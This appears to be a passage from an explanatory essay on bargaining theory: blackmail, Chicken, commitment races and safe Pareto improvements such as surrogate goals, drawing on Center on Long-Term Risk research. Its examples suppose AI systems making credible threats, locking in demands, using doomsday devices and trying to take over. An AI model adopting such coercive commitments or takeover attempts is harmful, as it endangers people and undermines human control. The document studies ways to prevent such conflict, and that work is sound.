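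### Making failure cheaper

An agent that refuses unfair demands at random still destroys value whenever it refuses. The parties might reduce this loss by agreeing in advance on a less destructive outcome if they fail to reach a deal. *Update for readers* gives the example of two countries that claim a territory worth 100. Each would lose 50 in a war. If both commit to demanding the whole territory, they fight and each ends up with −50, though either could have had 0 by giving up its claim.

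*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents whose programs can read one another and adjust their plans. It argues that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, none has a reason to refuse a fallback that gives each side at least what it would get in its worst efficient outcome. For the two countries, that means at least 0 each, so they avoid the war even if neither gets the territory. Armstrong's proposal gives the same result because each country thinks the other's fair share is nothing.

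This may not give both sides enough reason to take part. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, one agent turns down Yudkowsky's descending offers because it expects its opponent to demand more once the worst conflict is ruled out. The opponent could promise to demand no more than it would have otherwise, but it is hard to prove what that would have been. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the programs in the 2024 paper need reworking because they offer the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

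Making a failed negotiation less harmful is particularly risky when one side is making a threat. The woman who wrote the letters would rather burn £60 than have them released, which would cost her £100. But if she burned the money whenever she refused to pay, the man would no longer lose £10 when she refused, and that possible loss was his only reason not to make the demand.

### What refusing costs a weaker party

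The formula for how often to give in uses the other side's payoffs but not the agent's own losses, so the author can pay one time in seven whether the letters would embarrass her slightly or ruin her. If she follows this rule after a demand for £60, she loses about £94 on average, compared with £60 if she always pays and £100 if she never does. Accepting at random helps her much less than it helps the driver, because the man loses little by releasing the letters compared with the £60 he might gain.

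An agent can accept an extreme demand even less often. Suppose the owner of the ship on the rocks thinks £200 is a fair price for a tow, which would give the captain a profit of £100. The captain demands £5,050, for a profit of £4,950. The owner can accept just under 100/4,950 of the time, or about 2%, so she will almost certainly lose a ship worth £10,000 to avoid overpaying by £4,850.

That could still be a good policy if captains knew about it. An owner who always pays £5,050 is £4,950 better off than if she lost the ship. An owner who follows the rule is £9,800 better off when the captain asks for £200, but only about £100 better off on average when he asks for £5,050. Following the rule is therefore better if it gets her the fair price more than half the time. If this captain has never heard of her policy, she loses her ship by refusing, though her refusal may help other owners whose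 ships run into trouble later.

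## What if the stronger party commits first or cannot be influenced?

A captain who has already made himself unable to back down may ignore the shipowner's policy of refusing unfair demands, even if he has heard of it. Committing oneself in this way can strengthen a person's bargaining position even if they have no other advantage.

### Making a costly threat believable

Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A buyer who has only £50 may get a piano for £50, while a richer neighbour would have to pay more, because the seller knows it is useless to press the poorer buyer. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had this idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

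Threats often need this kind of weakness, because carrying one out usually hurts the threatener. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation points out that in a perfect equilibrium, the kind Rubinstein used, nobody carries out a threat in a one-off encounter, because the victim knows the threatener would back down.

The same reasoning implies that a Responder should accept $1 out of $10. If she rejects it, she is carrying out a costly threat of her own, as the agenda also notes. A Responder who rigidly refuses low offers can therefore get $5, in the same way that a rigid blackmailer gets £60.

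Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible, and the man with the letters could try any of them:

- He could bind himself irrevocably, by giving the letters to a friend with orders to publish.
- He could put up a forfeit. Suppose he leaves £15 with the friend, who will keep it if the author refuses and he doesn't release the letters. Backing down would then cost him £15, and releasing them only £10.
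- He could make the author unsure what would be rational for him, perhaps by hinting that a newspaper wants the letters.
- He could seem irrational, or really be irrational. Ellsberg's example of the latter was Hitler.

The author doesn't have to be certain that the blackmailer will go through with the release, since paying is the better choice whenever the chance of release is above 60%. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art, because the payoffs and risks that matter are the ones the two people perceive.

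### A rock marked $9

The extreme case of commitment is an opponent that can't respond to anything. In one version of the Ultimatum Game, two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. If one player is replaced by a rock with "$9" painted on it, the other player's best reply is to name $1, since any higher number gets nothing.

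But if a player is known for replying this way, people who would have asked for $5 have a reason to ask for $9 and to seem unable to ask for less. Causal decision theory doesn't protect her from this, since she can no longer affect their demand. Yudkowsky points out that evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, doesn't help either. In the ordinary Ultimatum Game, a Responder who follows it accepts $1, because once she has seen the offer, her answer is no longer evidence about it.

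Whether to give way to rocks therefore depends on how common they are. Suppose that everyone except the real rocks demands $9 from a player known to give way and $5 from a player known not to.

| Policy when the other number is $9 | Gain against a rock | Gain against anyone else | Better than always giving way if rocks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name $1 | $1 | $1 | – |
| Always name $5 | $0 | $5 | Fewer than 80% of opponents |
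| Name $1 just under 5/9 of the time | About $0.55 | $5 | Fewer than about 90% of opponents |

Under the last policy, a player accepts by chance, and nobody gains by imitating a rock. She loses an average of about 45 cents each time she meets a real one.

No policy does best against every opponent. Suppose a player always gives way to a rock marked "$9". Against a copy of herself, she can average at most $5, by symmetry, while the rock would get $9 from that copy. If she sometimes stands firm instead, she averages less than $1 against the $9 rock, while a rock marked "$1" would get the full dollar every time. Becoming a rock is not necessarily wise, since two rocks marked "$9" get nothing from each other. But anyone choosing a policy for answering rigid opponents has to guess which opponents she will meet.

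### Boulders, missing steering wheels and clerks

If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve, and it doesn't matter that you can't reason with it. Drivers' willingness to swerve doesn't cause boulders to roll down hills, so swerving won't lead to more of them.

A driver who throws away his steering wheel before a game of Chicken can no longer turn, but he threw the wheel away because he expected other people to swerve. Swerving rewards that decision, even if he has never heard of you, as long as he was counting on drivers who behave as you do. Throwing away the wheel is part of his threat, just as making himself spiteful would be part of a blackmailer's threat.

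Messengers are harder to classify. A company that doesn't want to pay refunds can staff its complaints desk with clerks who can't grant them or pass complaints upwards. Arguing with such a clerk is much like arguing with a rock. But a manager wrote the clerk's orders and may change them if enough customers leave. Similarly, the friend who holds the letters with instructions to publish can't bargain, but the man who gave those instructions could have chosen different ones.

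A victim often can't tell these cases apart when it matters. A car with no steering wheel looks the same whether the driver removed the wheel or a mechanic forgot to fit it, and a driver who removed it has a strong reason to blame the mechanic. It may help to ask who profits. If someone will collect the $9, somebody may have put the rock there on purpose. It also helps to know whether the obstacle existed before anyone could make money from it. But a cleverer opponent can plant misleading evidence about both, so these checks are least reliable against the most dangerous opponents.

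Treating an accident as a threat can lead to a larger loss. In the earlier game of Chicken, swerving 97% of the time was enough to deter aggressive drivers, but against a driver whose wheel fell off, the same policy turns a certain loss of 1 into an average loss of about 4. The mistake is worse in absolute terms for the author of the letters. If nothing could have influenced the man, refusing costs her £40 more than paying.

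### An argument open to both sides

Even if the author knows that the man deliberately bound himself, the updateless argument implies that she should refuse, because a man who foresaw her refusal would never have bound himself. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, object that he can reason the same way. On this reasoning, he should threaten her whatever her policy is, because a woman who foresaw his threat would never have adopted a policy of refusing.

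Each of them wants to keep a fixed policy and have the other adjust to it. Her reason for refusing whatever he does rests on the assumption that his policy depends on hers, and his reason for threatening whatever she does rests on the assumption that her policy depends on his. If both act on these reasons, he loses £10 and she loses £100.

Anthony DiGiovanni of CLR develops the objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He grants that updateless agents might avoid careless commitments, such as one made without considering an obvious compromise. But if two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand affect their own, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each should go straight if confident enough that the other will swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations will match.

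How confident they must be depends on the payoffs. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver does better by going straight if he is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve. If both drivers are 97% sure, both will go straight and crash. The man with the letters needs much less confidence, because a failed threat costs him only £10. He expects to gain by threatening if he thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that she will pay.

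DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that all sufficiently intelligent agents would adopt the same fair policy. Agents may have to make important commitments before they become that intelligent. Two agents can accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. And since the best way to bargain depends on the other party, agents with different histories may learn different habits, each of which worked well where it was learned.

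A reader of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrated the resulting regress with "HawkBot", a program that always plays aggressively. If an agent's opponent would yield to HawkBot, the agent should turn itself into HawkBot. The opponent should do the same if it predicts that the agent would yield, so the agent had better not yield. But an agent that never yields to HawkBot is more or less HawkBot itself, and two of them produce the worst possible outcome.

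Yudkowsky, replying to the same post, denied that updateless agents need to fear learning what others have done. Such an agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but thought the problem was deciding which facts should affect its actions. If its actions depend on what the other side does, it can avoid some disasters, but others can exploit it. Agents with different initial beliefs will settle this trade-off differently and may clash as a result.

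Soto also questioned whether greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself, since they improve equally. Smarter agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to get a slightly larger share for themselves, and it isn't obvious which ability will grow faster.

### What might break the tie

The objection shows only that updateless reasoning alone doesn't select the outcome without threats. Some other factor might, and there are candidates on both sides.

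Victims have a common interest in refusing, since each payment encourages further demands on other people. If they can coordinate, a blackmailer faces a whole group that refuses instead of one frightened victim. Fair demands are also safer than greedy ones. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that a wider range of agents will agree to fair demands, because they are in some sense symmetric, and that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetric fairness. An agent that bullies everyone will eventually meet others that fight back. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to treating this as certain.

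A blackmailer usually risks less than his victim does, and he chooses when to make the threat, so he can commit himself before she has given the matter any thought. Others may also doubt that she will keep to a policy of refusing. Acting on the latest information works well in most decisions, so ignoring what she has just learned about a threat means overcoming a strong habit.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives reasons why AI systems might make threats more effectively than people do. A system that can alter its own code could bind itself far more firmly than a human can with a vow. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may care little about their reputation. Kokotajlo describes agents that look only at consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to anyone whose threat is credible. Such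 agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have had time to consider whether the commitment is wise.

These considerations don't clearly favor either side. The common interest of victims is a strong reason for refusing where people hear about one another's conduct, as in a town or a trade. It is much weaker in a single encounter between two parties who will never deal with anyone else. The advantage of threatening first is greatest when the threatener would lose little by carrying out the threat and victims can't share information with one another.

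### Two demands for 60%

Commitments can be disastrous even if nobody is trying to blackmail anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses a different bargaining solution. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and their commitments lock them into all-out war, although both only meant to resist unfair treatment.

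A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case. Two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can create a successor that will demand 60% of it and cannot be persuaded to accept less. Because each AI needs time to check what the other has done, both may create these successors before learning that the other has done the same. The two demands would then total 120% of the resource.

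Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a conflict would destroy all of it. An AI that waits and accepts what is left can expect 40. One that locks in its demand gets 60 if the other gives way and nothing if the other has locked in too, so locking in seems better if the other is more than two-thirds likely to give way. If each puts that chance at 70%, both lock in and the whole 100 is lost, even though a successful demand would have gained either of them only 20 more than waiting.

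A party can add an escape clause to its commitment, such as "I demand 60% unless you have made an incompatible commitment", but CLR's agenda explains why an AI might reject this remedy. An opponent that knows about the clause has an incentive to lock in a high demand and wait for the other side to withdraw.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests a more moderate commitment, in which an agent threatens to fight only if the other side rejects a particular split, not whenever it refuses to give up everything. If both sides use the same bargaining solution to choose a split that gives each more than it would expect from a contest of threats, both prefer this kind of commitment and nobody fights. But the plan fails if they use different solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. The agenda therefore suggests committing to a longer procedure, such as alternating offers,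 instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the underlying difficulty as choosing among equilibria. A game may have several good equilibria, each slightly better for one player than for the other. If each player acts on the equilibrium it prefers, their combined actions may not form an equilibrium and may be bad for both.

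*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides an encounter into two phases. Each side first decides what to commit to and what to find out, and then they bargain. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are in the first phase, and Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated conditional policy but can't yet prove to others that she has done so. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, but only if he thinks it will influence her. She might therefore avoid learning about his commitments until her own is ready. This is risky because Bob may do the same, and then neither will find out in time that their demands conflict.

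### Making failure less harmful

Parties that can't be sure of agreeing on what is fair may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to disagree. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues describes one kind, in which the two countries have a fallback better than war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the general idea is that the agents make a failed negotiation less harmful but commit to bargaining as though it were just as harmful as before.

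A *surrogate goal* does this for threats. The target starts to care about something harmless as well, or appoints a representative who does, so that a threatener will threaten the harmless thing instead. Suppose the author of the letters puts all demands in the hands of a solicitor. She gives the solicitor binding instructions to treat "pay me £60 or I'll burn £9 of my own money" exactly like "pay me £60 or I'll release the letters". If the solicitor would have paid half the time in either case, the average results are:

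| What the man threatens to do | Author | Holder of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Release the letters, which costs him £10 | −£80 | +£25 |
| Burn £9 of his own money | −£30 | +£25.50 |

The man prefers the second threat because it is £1 cheaper to carry out, which saves him 50p on average. The author is £50 better off because a refusal no longer exposes her. He asks for as much as before and she pays as often as before, so neither has given up any bargaining power. He also still loses something when the solicitor refuses, whereas failure would cost him nothing if the author burned her own £60.

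The surrogate does make threats slightly more attractive. Suppose the author had been paying just under one time in seven. When a refusal cost him £10, his demand would narrowly lose money on average. When a refusal cost him £9, he would gain about 86p on average. She would have to pay less than about 13% of the time to make the demand unprofitable again.

Another method is to simulate the conflict. The parties make the demands they would have made anyway, but if the demands clash, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. CLR mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

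A *renegotiation* is a more general version. In CLR's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause to its strategy under which, if the other side has a similar clause and their demands still conflict, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices.

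Suppose the device would leave nothing of a future worth 100, while an ordinary struggle would leave 40, which each side has an even chance of winning. The clause then raises each side's expected payoff if they fail to agree from 0 to 20. The two sides still demand 130% between them and still fight, but they have saved 40 without agreeing on what either deserves.

### When would both sides accept?

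Agents may not adopt an arrangement even if it would make them all better off. As with Yudkowsky's descending offers, each may fear that protection from the worst conflicts will make the other greedier. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that shows why this matters. In their model, two countries can be certain of avoiding war only if war is damaging enough, because a settlement has to satisfy each country even if that country is secretly as strong as it could be.

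Suppose a territory is worth 100, and either country might be strong enough to expect a 70% chance of winning it. If war would do 10 worth of damage to each country, a strong country expects 60 from fighting, and no settlement can give both countries 60. If the damage to each would be 20, a strong country expects 50, which an even split can give to both. Less damaging wars can therefore leave less room for a peaceful settlement, unless both sides keep bargaining as though the damage would be high.

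CLR distinguishes two checks on an agent's demands. *Participation independence* means the agent demands the same amount whether or not its opponent takes part in the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* means it demands what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the opponent would not take part. An agent might demand 60% whatever its opponent does, but have demanded only 50% if it had never expected the arrangement to protect it. This agent passes the first check but fails the second. If the opponent then stays out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.

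The woman who wrote the letters would also be tempted to cheat. She doesn't care whether the man burns £9, so once he has stopped threatening the letters, she would like the solicitor to refuse every time. If the man suspects this, he will go back to threatening the letters. An AI would face the same problem of proof, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that it may not have easily identifiable goals. An AI might use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. This could show that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will answer a particular threat.

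Surrogates can also multiply. After coming to care about one harmless thing, the representative may want to protect it with another that is even easier to threaten, and so on. Each step has to make threats a little more attractive, so the target could end up giving away far more than it would have with a single surrogate.

The parties might disagree about which improvement to adopt, and so have to bargain over that too. One might favour a simulated war because it expects to win, while the other favours tossing a coin. DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 result avoids this problem under certain assumptions, including that agents commit independently and that nobody bargains harder against those who offer a fallback. CLR's agenda acknowledges that the second assumption could fail. Agents that opt out might take a crude sign, such as any use of safe Pareto improvements, as evidence that another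 agent is soft.

Early commitments could also rule out these arrangements. A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before deciding what else to commit to, since the agent would make any earlier demands without caring about the harmless thing. As a seemingly prudent precaution, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to protect what was left. CLR thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but that the chance they will be unable to is large enough to justify work on preventing it.

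Oesterheld has pointed out that showing such an arrangement is better than some default strategy doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy. The author is £50 better off with the solicitor than if she paid half the time when threatened with the release of the letters. She would be another £30 better off if the blackmailer expected no payment and left her alone. A surrogate goal limits the damage from a threat, but it doesn't change her chance of paying, so the blackmailer keeps his income.
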